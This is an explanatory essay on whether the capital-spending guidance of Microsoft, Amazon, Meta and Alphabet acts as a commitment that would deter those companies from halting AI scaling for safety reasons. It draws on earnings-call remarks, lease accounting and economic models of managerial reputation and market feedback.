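# Public Capital-Spending Guidance as a Commitment to Keep Scaling AI

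## What capital-spending guidance is and what the four companies have said

Capital-spending guidance is a company's public forecast of how much it will spend on long-lasting assets, such as buildings and machines, over a coming quarter or year. Many listed companies publish it, usually for an audience of investors, but the guidance of Microsoft, Amazon, Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram) and Alphabet (which owns Google) has drawn wider interest. In *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally on the blog Platformonomics, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated that at the end of October the four companies together expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. By the same tally, they spent about $250 billion in 2024. Most of the money goes into data centers and the chips inside them, which AI developers use to train new models and to run finished ones for customers.

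Forecasts this large matter to anyone who wants AI developers to be able to stop quickly if a model turns out to be dangerous. If executives have told investors, quarter after quarter, that spending will rise, they may fear that stopping would look like going back on their word, and that fear may deter them. Whether guidance has this effect depends on what it is and what a company loses by abandoning it.

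### Capex, the earnings call and the consensus

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. A company subtracts wages and electricity from its profit roughly as it uses them. If it buys $6 billion of servers and expects them to last six years, it subtracts about $1 billion from profit in each of those years, a charge called depreciation. Alphabet assumes a six-year life for its servers and networking equipment, according to remarks Fitzgerald quotes from its October call, and seven to forty years for its data centers. Heavy capex therefore reduces this year's profit only modestly, even though the company pays much of the cash at once.

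Investors track cash through a separate figure, free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus cash spent on capex. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported $55.4 billion in cash from operations and $35.8 billion in cash spent on capex, which left $19.6 billion in free cash flow. But it reported total capex of $41 billion for the same quarter. Microsoft had explained in October 2025 that the gap between the two capex figures comes mostly from finance leases, and the rest from goods it has received but not yet paid for. A finance lease is a long lease that accountants treat much like a purchase. The company counts the full value of the leased building as capex when the lease begins, but pays the rent over many years.

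Amazon and Microsoft measure "capex" differently. Amazon gives its forecast as "cash CapEx", while Microsoft's includes finance leases. A total for the four companies therefore combines different measures and is best read as a rough figure.

Executives usually give guidance on the earnings call, a webcast held every three months after the company publishes its results. The chief executive and chief financial officer present the results and take questions from analysts at banks and brokers, who publish forecasts and ratings of the company's shares. The written results may contain no forecast. In its release for the quarter to September 2025, Microsoft gave no guidance and said it would do so on the call.

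The form of the guidance varies by company. Alphabet and Meta give a range for the calendar year, while Amazon gives a single approximate figure. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave no annual dollar figure and said only that capital spending would grow faster in fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026) than in fiscal 2025. By April 2026 she was giving a dollar figure for the calendar year. Karl Keirstead, an analyst at the bank UBS, calculated that it implied about $120 billion of spending in the second half of the year, and asked how confident Hood was of getting enough components "to hit that number". Hood replied that she felt "quite good" about it.

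Analysts also publish capex forecasts, and the average or median of these is the consensus. For the quarter to September 2026, Microsoft had guided to capex of over $50 billion. The consensus was $50.67 billion, according to 凤凰网's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the results, and actual capex was $45.2 billion. The consensus was close to Microsoft's guidance, as one would expect when management decides how much to spend and outsiders have little else to go on. A company that misses its guidance will therefore usually miss the consensus too.

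### Commitments and halts

Economists use the word commitment for a statement or act that would leave a person or company worse off if they changed course later. A tenant who signs a ten-year lease with no way out has made a commitment, because leaving early would cost her money, whereas a tenant who only tells the landlord that she means to stay for ten years has stated an intention. A statement alone can also be a commitment if breaking it would lead to damages in court, a lower share price, or being believed less the next time. Whether guidance is a commitment therefore depends on what the company would lose by going back on it, however firm or soft the language.

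In a training halt, a developer stops training more capable models but continues its other work. Both take a great many chips. On the January 2026 call, Hood told analysts that Microsoft divides incoming chips among its own products, its research teams and the customers of Azure, its cloud-computing business (Microsoft, 2026). A company in that position could stop training, give the researchers' share to paying customers and still spend what it had forecast.

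A release halt comes later, when the developer has finished a model but withholds it from users. This puts revenue at risk, along with some of the reason for future spending, but it need not change the current year's capex.

A building halt means that the company stops buying chips and constructing data centers. It is the only kind of halt that directly contradicts capital-spending guidance. But a training halt that lasted for years might leave a company with more chips on order than it could use, and it would then have to lower its guidance. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which AI risks would make it add safeguards, delay or stop.

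### The forecasts for 2026 and 2027

The table shows Fitzgerald's tally of the four companies' forecasts for calendar 2026 at three dates, in billions of dollars. The bottom row gives the totals, counting Microsoft's January figure as $140 billion.

| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
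| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (outside estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Sum | 630–660 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Fitzgerald quotes Amazon and Alphabet executives giving their companies' October figures. Herrera (2026) reports the same upper limit for Meta and the same October figure for Microsoft in the Fortune report *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

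Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each raised their forecasts by 10 to 12 percent between January and October, measured from the middle of each range. None of them had lowered the top or bottom of its range at either later date in the table. The idea that guidance only goes up comes from this pattern.

By the October calls, the four companies had already spent over $515 billion, about 70 percent of the total forecast for 2026. Reaching that total still required a steep increase in spending. Alphabet had to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion in the last quarter to reach its range, after $51.4 billion in the third, and Meta needed roughly $49 billion to $59 billion, after $34.9 billion. With about two months left in the year, both companies' ranges were still $10 billion wide.

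The guidance for 2027 is much vaguer. Amazon expects "to spend meaningfully more in 2027", and Alphabet still expects its capex "to increase significantly". Microsoft expects its spending to grow faster in the second half of its fiscal year, which is the first half of calendar 2027. 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*, a Chinese-language summary of Hood's remarks, lists the causes as processors, more expensive memory and storage, and late-arriving outside capacity. None of these statements includes a dollar figure, but Fitzgerald guesses that the four companies will together spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market", where "pacing" means a deliberate slowdown.

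The timing of a halt therefore affects what guidance a company would have to retract. In January 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had given dollar figures for the year ahead. If they keep to that timetable, a company that halted construction in December 2026 would have to retract only a general description of its 2027 spending, but by February it would have to retract a dollar figure.

### How Microsoft's forecast fell by $15 billion while its plans stayed the same

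Microsoft's row in the table looks like a rise from $140 billion to $175 billion and then a small dip. The company's transcripts give a different history. The January figure was never Microsoft's. Hood offered no total for 2026 on that call, and said only that capex in the next quarter would be lower than the $37.5 billion just reported. In April came a forecast that falls between two columns of the table: Microsoft expected to invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026. Every Microsoft revision since then has been downward. (The table has no April column for the other three companies either, so any step they took that month is equally invisible in it.)

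The sequence below begins in July 2025 with a quarterly forecast. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, recorded the forecast when the results were released.

| Date of call | Microsoft's capex forecast | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | $30 billion for the September quarter | The actual figure was $34.9 billion |
| October 2025 | Faster growth in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025 | More spending on chips as demand rose |
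| January 2026 | A fall in the next quarter; no annual figure | Normal variation in building and lease timing |
| April 2026 | Roughly $190 billion for calendar 2026 | About $25 billion of it from higher component prices |
| July 2026 | About $175 billion for calendar 2026 | Future leases moved out of capex |
| October 2026 | About $170 billion for calendar 2026 | Late deliveries of outside capacity |

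About one-eighth of the $190 billion April figure reflected higher prices for components such as memory and bought no additional computing power. The figure can therefore be only a loose measure of real activity. Hood had warned in January that rising memory prices would affect capital spending.

Then in July the number went down. Microsoft announced that, from the start of fiscal 2027, it would assume a useful life of 25 years for its data centers and office buildings, up from 15. Hood said the change reflected the company's operating history and expected use of the buildings. She added that it would affect capex most, because more of the company's future data-center leases would become operating leases, which capex excludes.

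A data center's assumed life can affect reported capex because of lease accounting. Under US rules, a lease counts as a finance lease if it meets any one of several tests. One test is whether the lease covers most of the asset's remaining life, which companies commonly take to mean at least three-quarters. If a new data center has an assumed life of 15 years, a 15-year lease covers all of it, so it is a finance lease and its full value goes into capex. If the assumed life is 25 years, the same lease covers only 60 percent. Unless it meets one of the other tests, it is an operating lease, and the company reports the cost as rent over the years.

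Hood said that, apart from this effect, Microsoft's investment expectations for calendar 2026 "remain unchanged". The new forecast was approximately $175 billion. She did not repeat the old figure of $190 billion on the July call, but Morningstar analyst Dan Romanoff cited it in a note that CFO Dive quoted, and he attributed the whole reduction to the reclassified leases. That fits Hood's account, since she named no other cause.

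Microsoft still planned to occupy the same buildings and fill them with the same chips, so the 8 percent drop between its two headline forecasts did not reflect a cutback. The change in definition also makes the forecasts harder to compare. On the April definition, Microsoft's October forecast would be about $185 billion, and the total for the four companies about $735 billion to $755 billion. Since $15 billion can leave a forecast without any change in what a company builds, a company's plans could also change while its forecast stays steady.

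### The October reduction

The cut from $175 billion to $170 billion was a real but small reduction, about 3 percent, in the spending Microsoft expected to record that year. It resulted from lower spending than expected in the September quarter. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reported that capex for the quarter was $45.2 billion, while the company had forecast more than $50 billion. A year earlier, Microsoft had exceeded its quarterly forecast by about the same amount.

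Hood attributed the shortfall to delays in third-party capacity that Microsoft had expected, and said that demand still exceeded supply. According to another Chinese-language report, 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), some contracts to use graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) had slipped into the first half of 2027. The suppliers may be specialist cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's chips. If late delivery of their capacity lowers Microsoft's capex, then at least some of these contracts must count as capex once the capacity arrives, as finance leases do. On this account, the $5 billion of spending has been delayed by a few months rather than cancelled.

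Microsoft may be partly responsible for the late deliveries. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN, one of Microsoft's specialist suppliers, pushed a revenue target from the end of 2026 to January 2027 or possibly February. IREN blamed supplier scheduling and a design revision by a customer it did not name. CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for an upgrade to the networking equipment at IREN, which moved the start of some services to January or February. If both accounts describe the same contract, Microsoft's request caused part of the delay.

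Either way, this was a postponement during a shortage. Microsoft's shares rose about 2.5 percent in after-hours trading that day, though Azure's growth had also beaten expectations. The episode shows that a company can lower its annual figure and explain why in a sentence. A company that deliberately stopped building while customers were still waiting for capacity would find that much harder to explain.

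### The question and four answers

There are four answers to whether the market would see an abrupt halt to AI scaling as a broken promise, and whether that prospect would deter a company from halting. The first is that guidance works as a promise, because executives who have repeated and raised a figure in front of analysts would lose credibility and share value by abandoning it. The second is that guidance is only a forecast, which companies are free to revise and which a US legal rule called the safe harbor often shields from investor lawsuits. The third is that the real constraints are revenue targets and purchase commitments (contracts to buy goods, capacity or energy in future whether or not the buyer still wants them). The fourth is that guidance commits a company to computing capacity but not to a particular use of it, so a developer could stop training larger models and still spend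 the full amount it had forecast.

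## The case that guidance works as a promise

On this view, a company that keeps repeating and raising a spending forecast gives other people reasons to rely on it. Analysts base revenue forecasts on the planned data centers, and suppliers expand to equip them. An executive who then stopped building would disappoint both groups and might lead people to suspect that she had misjudged the plan from the start. Even if she were right to stop, and knew it, the share price and her own reputation could suffer.

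Some parts of this argument appear in published work. Sequoia's *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* argues that the large cloud companies push one another to spend. Several economists have built models of managers who follow the market's opinion against their own information, or who persist with a bad project to protect their reputations. None of this work concerns a halt for safety, so applying it to AI developers is an inference, as is the idea that published guidance is what holds an executive to the plan.

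### How a spending forecast becomes a revenue forecast

Capex guidance is a forecast of costs, but analysts can turn it into a forecast of revenue if the company sells all the computing power it can install. Both Microsoft and Amazon have described themselves that way. On Microsoft's October 2025 call, chief executive Satya Nadella said the company would increase its AI capacity by over 80 percent that fiscal year and roughly double its data-center footprint in two years (Microsoft, 2025). Hood then forecast that Azure's revenue would grow about 37 percent in the next quarter at constant exchange rates, and said demand was well ahead of available capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made the link more directly in February 2026, saying "we're monetizing capacity as fast as we can install it" (quoted in Ben Thompson, *Amazon Earnings, CapEx Concerns, Commodity AI*, Stratechery, 2026).

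A simple example with invented numbers shows how an analyst uses such statements and how a halt in building would change her forecast. A company guides to $100 billion of capex this year, spread evenly across quarters. Its existing data centers bring in $100 billion of cloud revenue a year. The analyst assumes that new capacity takes two quarters to come into service, and that every $10 billion of it then brings in $1 billion a quarter. For simplicity, she ignores next year's spending. On July 1 the company stops building for the rest of the year.

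| Invented figures, in billions of dollars | Original plan | Halt from July 1 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capex this year | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Cloud revenue this year | 107.5 | 107.5 | 0 |
| Cloud revenue next year | 137.5 | 120 | −17.5 |
| Cloud growth next year | 28% | 12% | −16 points |

The halt doesn't reduce this year's revenue, because nothing bought after June would have come into service before January. It also leaves the company with $50 billion more cash, before any cancellation fees. It hurts only next year's forecast, in which growth falls by more than half.

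Many analysts then convert the forecast into a price target, an estimate of what the shares should be worth in about a year. Suppose this analyst expects the company to keep 30 percent of its cloud revenue as operating profit (Amazon reported 35 percent for AWS, its cloud business, in the last quarter of 2025) and values the company at 20 times next year's profit. The missing $17.5 billion of revenue lowers her profit forecast by $5.25 billion and her valuation by $105 billion, about twice what the halt saves in cash.

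That $105 billion is probably too high, because multiplying one year's profit by 20 assumes the shortfall recurs every year. If the company started building again in January and its customers waited, most of the revenue would arrive late, and the loss would be far smaller. To correct for this, the analyst needs a restart date, but a company that has stopped because a model looks dangerous may be unable to give one.

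Once other analysts make similar calculations, the consensus revenue forecast depends on the planned data centers, and investors compare the company's next results with that forecast. Suppliers also plan around their customers' intentions, which is why a customer's design change could help delay IREN's revenue target. A halt at one of the four companies would therefore upset forecasts at many others, whose executives would have to explain the change to their own investors.

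### What analysts ask, and what executives answer

If a company changes its guidance, someone will ask about it on the next call. In April 2026 Keirstead asked how confident Hood was of hitting Microsoft's number, which came close to treating a forecast as a promise. More often, analysts ask whether the spending makes sense, and executives' answers give investors reasons to expect more of it. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the risk of underinvesting in AI was far greater than the risk of overinvesting.

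Hood gave a fuller answer in October 2025. Mark Moerdler of the broker Bernstein asked her what he called "the number one question I receive," which was whether the industry could earn a return on all this investment or was in a bubble. He also asked what she would watch to make sure Microsoft was not overbuilding.

Hood began with nearly $400 billion of contracted business that Microsoft had yet to deliver, with an average duration of about two years. She said that serving those contracts alone required a great deal of building. She argued that the risk was smaller than it looked, because the chips last about as long as the contracts they serve. The buildings last 15 to 20 years, and she had "very high" confidence that Microsoft would need them all. She had expected supply to catch up with demand, but it had not, so she concluded that "we do need to spend."

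This answer partly supports the promise view. Hood justified the spending by citing signed contracts and unmet demand, not Microsoft's earlier guidance, and those reasons would have been just as strong if she had never published a forecast. But her answer gives investors a public standard for judging a later halt. She told them that Microsoft must spend because it is short of capacity, so she could not easily stop while it was still short without explaining what had become more important.

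On the same call, Brad Zelnick of Deutsche Bank raised the opposite concern. He asked Hood how much revenue Azure was losing for lack of capacity, and whether customers might take their work elsewhere. He was already counting unbuilt data centers as lost sales.

Yet the analysts also raised reasons for caution. Moerdler asked about building too much. Brent Thill of Jefferies raised investors' worries that Microsoft depended on a few very large customers, and Mark Murphy of JP Morgan asked whether AI companies could honor contracts worth 20 times their current revenue. An executive who wanted to slow down for commercial reasons could have drawn some of her arguments from these questions.

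### Microsoft's slowdown in early 2025

In early 2025, Microsoft slowed or paused some data-center projects while repeating its plan to spend about $80 billion that fiscal year.

Someone who sees guidance as a promise would point out that Microsoft kept its spending figure while changing the projects that made it up, as a company would if it thought investors would hold it to the figure. The same facts also show that a company can stop work at particular sites, perhaps for months, without retracting anything it has told investors.

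In February 2026 Thompson wrote that Microsoft "surely erred by temporarily pausing its level of CapEx spending" a year earlier. He thought that without the pause Azure would probably have reached 40 percent growth, a figure he called "magic". He described the episode as "a cautionary tale to anyone else thinking about reducing their pace of investment".

Thompson gives no calculation for this, and the same article also gives a second explanation for the missing growth. Microsoft chose to give more of its new computing power to its own products than to Azure's customers, a decision Thompson approves of. That also held Azure back, so the pause was not the only cause. The gap was small in any case. Azure had grown 39 percent at constant exchange rates in the quarter to September 2025, and Hood then forecast about 37 percent.

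His complaint was also about lost sales. He did not accuse Microsoft of misleading anyone, and he would have had little basis for doing so, since the company had reaffirmed its plan. Even so, the episode would worry an executive considering a halt. Microsoft slowed down only modestly and kept its annual forecast, but within a year the slowdown had become a standard example of a mistake because demand turned out to be strong. A halt for safety would be much larger, and would probably also come while demand was strong.

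### Pressure from rivals

Sequoia explains why a company might keep building even if its executives would rather go slower. The essay starts by supposing that you know AI will matter as much as the internet and that you own the only AI company in the world. It argues that you would take your time, waiting for some revenue, seeing how the new cooling systems performed, and putting power stations in the right places. You would avoid committing to years of construction in advance, since the models and chips might change and leave the buildings out of date. So a strong belief in AI doesn't fully explain how fast companies are building.

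The rest of the explanation is competition among Microsoft, Amazon and Google. When one raises its spending, the others have a reason to follow, and each can tell itself that it has the money. Shortages of land, power and labor make this worse, because a company that waits may lose them to a rival. Sequoia adds that overbuilding can be a rational defense, since only companies able to survive large write-offs can stay in such a race. Thompson similarly argues that if Amazon falls behind Google in AI, it may lose other cloud business too.

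Guidance contributes to this, but Sequoia's argument doesn't depend on it. Each company learns from its rivals' quarterly earnings calls roughly how much they plan to spend, so when one plans an increase, the others soon know. But rivals can also learn about one another's plans from land purchases and suppliers, and they would still fear losing customers if all four companies stopped publishing forecasts.

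Companies' reasons for not halting affect what kind of halt is feasible. If they fear that rivals will take the land and the customers, a halt that all of them observed would remove most of that fear. If they are held back by a promise to investors, each company would still have to explain the halt to its shareholders, although it could say that no competitor was gaining on it.

### Choosing what the market already favors

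Guidance can work as a promise only if a well-informed executive has a reason to keep building against her own evidence. *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* (Brandenburger and Polak, 1996) gives one. Managers who care about the current share price may do what investors think the company should do, even when the managers know better.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Investors think there is a 70 percent chance that building is the right choice and a 30 percent chance that stopping is. The manager receives a private signal, such as an internal report, that points to the right choice 80 percent of the time. The company will be worth 1 if she chooses correctly and 0 if not.

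The signal can point to stopping in two ways. Either building is right and the signal is wrong, with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, or stopping is right and the signal is correct, with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The chance that building is right after a "stop" signal is therefore 0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.24), or about 0.37. The same arithmetic gives about 0.90 after a "build" signal.

| Manager's private signal | How often it occurs | Chance that building is right | Chance that stopping is right |
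| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Build" | 62% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| "Stop" | 38% | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Investors see what the manager does but not her signal. If they assume that managers follow their signals, they value a company that builds at 0.90 and one that stops at 0.63. They think a manager who stops has probably chosen well, but they are less sure of it because her choice goes against their own opinion. A manager with a "stop" signal who cares only about today's price will therefore build, and her company's shares will trade at 0.90 when she knows that the company is worth 0.37.

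Investors may come to realize that managers build regardless of their signals. They then learn nothing from a decision to build, so they value a company that builds at 0.70, their original estimate. If they still assume that anyone who stops must have had a "stop" signal, they value a company that stops at 0.63. Building still brings the higher price, so managers keep building even though investors aren't fooled. Managers are right 70 percent of the time, but would be right 80 percent of the time if they followed their signals.

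Brandenburger and Polak show that the market's prejudice can prevail however many well-informed companies face a similar decision. They also show that managers who chase share prices use information strictly less efficiently than profit-maximizing companies that copy one another. In the example, the first of several profit-maximizing companies to decide would follow its own signal, and the rest would learn something from its choice. If the first cared only about its share price, it would build regardless of its signal, and the others would learn nothing.

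The example depends heavily on how the manager weighs today's price against the company's eventual value. Once investors have realized that everyone builds, she will ignore a "stop" signal only if today's price gets more than about 79 percent of the weight. An executive who expects to stay for years seems unlikely to care that much about today's price, though one whose company needs outside money soon might. Amazon announced $200 billion of capex for 2026 when analysts expected its operations to produce $178 billion in cash, according to figures that Stratechery quotes. But Amazon could borrow the difference, and lenders care more about repayment than growth, so they might not object to a halt that saved cash.

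The deterrent to stopping is strongest when the evidence of danger is weak or secret. If the manager's signal were right 90 percent of the time, investors would put a value of 0.79 on a company that stopped, and always building would no longer bring the best price. A manager who cared only about the price would then ignore slightly more than half of her "stop" signals and follow the rest. If she could show investors the signal, they would value the company at 0.63 if it stopped and 0.37 if it built, so the share price would favor stopping.

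Finally, investors have to favor building already. If they put the odds at 30 percent, the same reasoning would lead managers to stop when they should build. Amazon's shares opened 9 percent lower the day after it announced the $200 billion, so investors do not always reward a higher figure.

In the example, "right" means right for shareholders, which raises a further difficulty for AI safety. If a dangerous AI model would mostly harm other people, even a manager who ignored the share price and maximized the company's long-run value might not halt. The economic model shows how the market can suppress a halt that would be good for the company, but it gives no reason to expect a halt that would be good only for everyone else.

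### When investors can see the spending but not its value

Brandenburger and Polak take the market's opinion as given. Bebchuk and Stole, in a 1994 working paper, explain why investors might read high spending as good news. A manager who cares about the short-term share price invests too little in long-term projects if investors cannot see how much she invests, and too much if they can see the amount but not how productive the investment is. Companies with excellent opportunities have reason to invest heavily, so investors take heavy investment as a sign of such opportunities, and other companies spend more to look as if they have them.

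Capex guidance and quarterly reports let anyone look up how much the four companies spend, but outsiders can hardly tell what a given data center will earn. Publishing the spending figures may therefore encourage spending even if nobody thinks of them as promises. The effect would weaken as returns became visible, for example if a company reported what its AI services earned on the equipment that runs them.

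Aghion and Stein (2004), in *Growth vs. Margins*, consider how such a pattern changes over time. In their model, a manager divides her effort between expanding sales and improving profit margins, and she cares about both current profit and the share price. If investors believe she is pursuing growth, they judge her mainly by growth, because that is where her ability will show, and this gives her a reason to keep pursuing it. If they expect her to work on margins, she has a reason to do that instead, so either strategy can sustain itself.

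The idea comes partly from Amazon's early history. Until about the end of 1999, analysts valued the company almost entirely on measures of growth. It then spent nearly two years working almost exclusively on costs. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, said it could balance growth and costs only after that.

In the model, growth is the better strategy as long as the pool of unserved customers is larger than 1 on the paper's scale. A manager who ignored the share price would begin to shift toward margins at that point. In one numerical example, a manager who cares about the share price keeps pursuing growth until the pool shrinks to 0.71. If investors use simpler methods and look only at growth, she continues until it reaches 0.65. When she does switch, she drops growth entirely for margins instead of balancing the two.

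This model comes closest to describing an abrupt halt as a broken promise. A company can keep a strategy for too long because any gradual change would disappoint investors, and then have to change all at once. Thompson's "magic" 40 percent suggests that some people watch Azure's growth as analysts once watched Amazon's. But the manager in this model is trapped by expectations about sales, so a company could escape by keeping up its growth with less capex. Continuing to spend would not free it if its growth fell.

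### Changing course as an admission of error

The second economic model that supports the promise view concerns the manager's reputation more than the company's price. *Mnemonomics* (Baliga and Ely, 2011) summarizes a 1989 model by Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut in which someone who reverses an earlier investment loses reputation. A good decision-maker would have known better at the start, so changing course reveals that the first choice was poorly informed. Economists call the result the Concorde effect, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding even when they knew it would lose money.

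In another invented example, half of all finance chiefs can foresee demand and are always right when they decide to build. The other half guess, and are right half the time when they build. A year later, each privately learns whether building was correct. Those with foresight never need to reverse, so anyone who does must be a guesser. If every mistaken guesser stops, the chance that a finance chief who continues has foresight rises from one-half to two-thirds. A mistaken guesser therefore looks as if she probably has foresight if she continues, but reveals that she guessed if she stops, so she will waste a good deal of the company's money before stopping.

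Carrying on helps her only if she alone learns the bad news. If investors could see it too, they would know she had been wrong whether or not she changed course. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) tested the general idea in experiments in *The Role of Information Asymmetry in Escalation Phenomena* and found that unequal information plays a key role in when people escalate their commitment to an earlier choice. They point out that an organization can change this through its design and its rewards.

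The model also requires that a reversal reflects on the person's skill, and a halt for safety may not. Finance chiefs are expected to foresee demand, but not that a particular AI model will help its users build weapons. An excellent forecaster could face that discovery as easily as a poor one, so stopping because of it should do little harm to a finance chief's reputation, provided investors believe the explanation.

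Outsiders might not believe a company that gives a respectable reason for stopping. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev (2013), in *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd*, show why managers with a worse reason for stopping use a respectable one as cover. In their model, managers pay to keep running projects that may never pay off, and they grow more pessimistic as time passes without success. Better managers have projects with larger potential payoffs and wait longer before giving up. Outsiders therefore treat giving up as a sign of low ability, which leads all managers to delay it.

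Then an event forces some projects to close, regardless of how good their managers are. Outsiders can see which projects close but not which ones the event affected, so managers of weak projects close them at the same time and blame the event. Under parameters the authors consider reasonable, an event that forces 1 percent of projects to close leads managers to close 10 percent.

Applied to AI, the model suggests that if one company halted alone, investors might wonder whether it had found a dangerous AI system or was using safety as an excuse for a shortage of customers. They would have less reason to think badly of any one company if a public accident or a government order had plainly forced a respected competitor to stop as well. Companies would therefore find it much easier to join a halt than to start one.

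The prospect of such an event also makes managers wait. Those with weak projects hold on in the hope that the event will give them cover to close. That makes closing early look even worse, so managers with better projects hold on too. By this reasoning, an AI company that expected governments to order a pause next year would have a motive not to stop on its own this year.

One difference favors the company that stops first. Managers in the model close their projects for good, whereas a developer could resume building once it had dealt with the danger. If it resumed quickly and its customers were still waiting, investors would have good evidence that weak demand had not caused the pause.

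## The case that guidance is a forecast companies are free to revise

When a company publishes a spending forecast, investors respond by buying or selling its shares, and analysts question the figure and publish their own forecasts. Several groups of researchers have argued that companies give capex guidance partly to get this response. Management says what it intends to spend, watches the reaction, and changes the plan if it learns something new. A company that works this way does not break its word when it revises a forecast, because it published the forecast to test it.

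Revising guidance in response to outside feedback makes sense only if outsiders know things that management doesn't. Executives know their own customers and costs best, but an analyst who follows a whole industry may notice sooner that suppliers are running late or that demand elsewhere is weakening. *Managerial Learning from Analyst Feedback to Voluntary Capex Guidance* (Bae, Biddle and Park, 2022) cites mixed evidence, with some studies in which analysts know more than managers about the industry and the wider economy, and others in which analysts mostly pass on what managers have told them.

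### Learning from the share price

Jayaraman and Wu (2020), in *Should I Stay or Should I Grow?*, studied capex forecasts by US companies between 2003 and 2015. Companies tended to raise their capex for the year when their shares rose on the forecast, and to cut it when the shares fell. This pattern appeared only for forecasts that encouraged informed trading, which is trading by people who have learned something from research that the share price does not yet reflect. If a forecast leaves such people little to gain from more research, management can probably learn little from a movement in the price. The adjustments were also larger when outsiders were well informed, and smaller when managers were.

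The pattern seems to be stronger when a new investment opportunity appears suddenly. Fox, Kim and Schonberger (2026), in *Investment Opportunities, Market Feedback, and Voluntary Disclosure*, compared oil and gas companies with other capital-intensive companies during the US shale boom. The oil and gas companies issued more capex forecasts and fewer earnings forecasts, and their spending followed the market's reactions more closely. AI has put the large cloud companies in a similar position, with much to invest in and little certainty about the returns. They can also see one another's forecasts, and according to *Peers’ Disclosure of Investment Plans and Market Feedback to Managers* (2024), managers learn more from share prices when their competitors publish capex guidance.

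Managers who wanted only to please investors could also produce these findings, because they would spend more after a good reaction and less after a bad one, as in Brandenburger and Polak's model. But they would be ignoring their own information, so their companies should do worse. Jayaraman and Wu found instead that spending adjustments in response to the market were followed by better performance. Fox and colleagues found the same link, and it was stronger for oil and gas companies during the boom. This favors the explanation that managers at the average company learn from the market, at least where better performance means higher profits.

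*Managerial Learning from Decoding Noisy Stock Prices* (Kwan, Lin and Liu, 2022) looked more directly for signs that managers learn from stock prices. It measured how many financial articles people at each company read. When reading rose by one standard deviation, the company's research and development spending became 26 percent more responsive to its market valuation. This is some evidence that managers study the price before acting on it, though the finding is about research and development spending, not spending on data centers.

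The effect of share prices on capex may be small. Bae and colleagues found that a share-price reaction one standard deviation better went with extra capex worth about 0.24 percent of the company's net property, plant and equipment (PP&E, the book value of its buildings and machines after depreciation). For a company with $200 billion of PP&E, that would be about $500 million. The estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the effect became significant when they used Jayaraman and Wu's method, which leaves out capex forecasts issued together with earnings forecasts.

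In Bae and colleagues' sample, 72 percent of capex forecasts came out with the company's results. If the shares then moved, investors could have been responding to profit, sales or the forecast, so neither researchers nor managers can easily isolate the forecast's effect.

### Why a price move is hard to read

Even if the share price reacted only to the capex forecast, the reaction would not tell a manager whether to spend more or less. In an example from Bae and colleagues, investors expect a company to guide to capex of 90 but believe 100 would be best. The table applies this example to four possible forecasts, assuming that spending too much is as costly as spending too little by the same amount. Investors already expected the forecast to be 10 away from 100, so the shares rise if it is closer than that and fall if it is further away.

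| Company's guidance | Distance from 100 | Share price | What investors would prefer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 20 | Falls | More spending |
| 95 | 5 | Rises | More spending |
| 105 | 5 | Rises | Less spending |
| 120 | 20 | Falls | Less spending |

A manager who always spent more after the share price rose and less after it fell would do what investors wanted at 95 and 120, but the opposite of what they wanted at 80 and 105. To interpret the price correctly, she would need to know both how much spending investors had expected and how much they thought best. Price reactions to earnings are easier to interpret because investors nearly always prefer higher earnings.

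The fall in Amazon's shares after its $200 billion forecast is hard to interpret for the same reason. Investors may well have thought the figure too high, but Amazon reported its results at the same time, so the fall alone could not show that. Amazon did not cut the forecast in response, and later raised it.

### What analysts' forecasts add

An analyst's forecast is easier to interpret than a share price because it contains a figure for capex. Bae and colleagues used these forecasts to measure feedback. Their sample covers 6,430 company-years from 2009 to 2014, for US-listed companies outside finance and utilities. In 2,507 of those, the company gave guidance in the first quarter, as a figure or range for that year's capex. The researchers subtracted the guidance from the median of the forecasts that analysts published after it, then divided the difference by the company's PP&E at the start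 of the year. They used only forecasts published before the next quarterly results or the next revision, so that analysts were not reacting to later news.

Suppose a company starts the year with $100 billion of PP&E and issues capex guidance of $50 billion. If the median analyst then forecasts $53 billion, the feedback is $3 billion, or 3 percent of PP&E. The study's coefficient for actual spending is 0.576, so on average this company would spend about $1.7 billion more than if analysts had simply repeated its guidance. The coefficient for revisions to guidance is only 0.057, so the company would raise its published forecast by about $170 million.

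Spending therefore changed about ten times as much as guidance did. Companies revised their forecasts 1.7 times a year on average, so later revisions may have closed some of the gap. The two coefficients also come from slightly different samples. Still, companies that felt bound by their published figures would be unlikely to have let spending differ so much from them.

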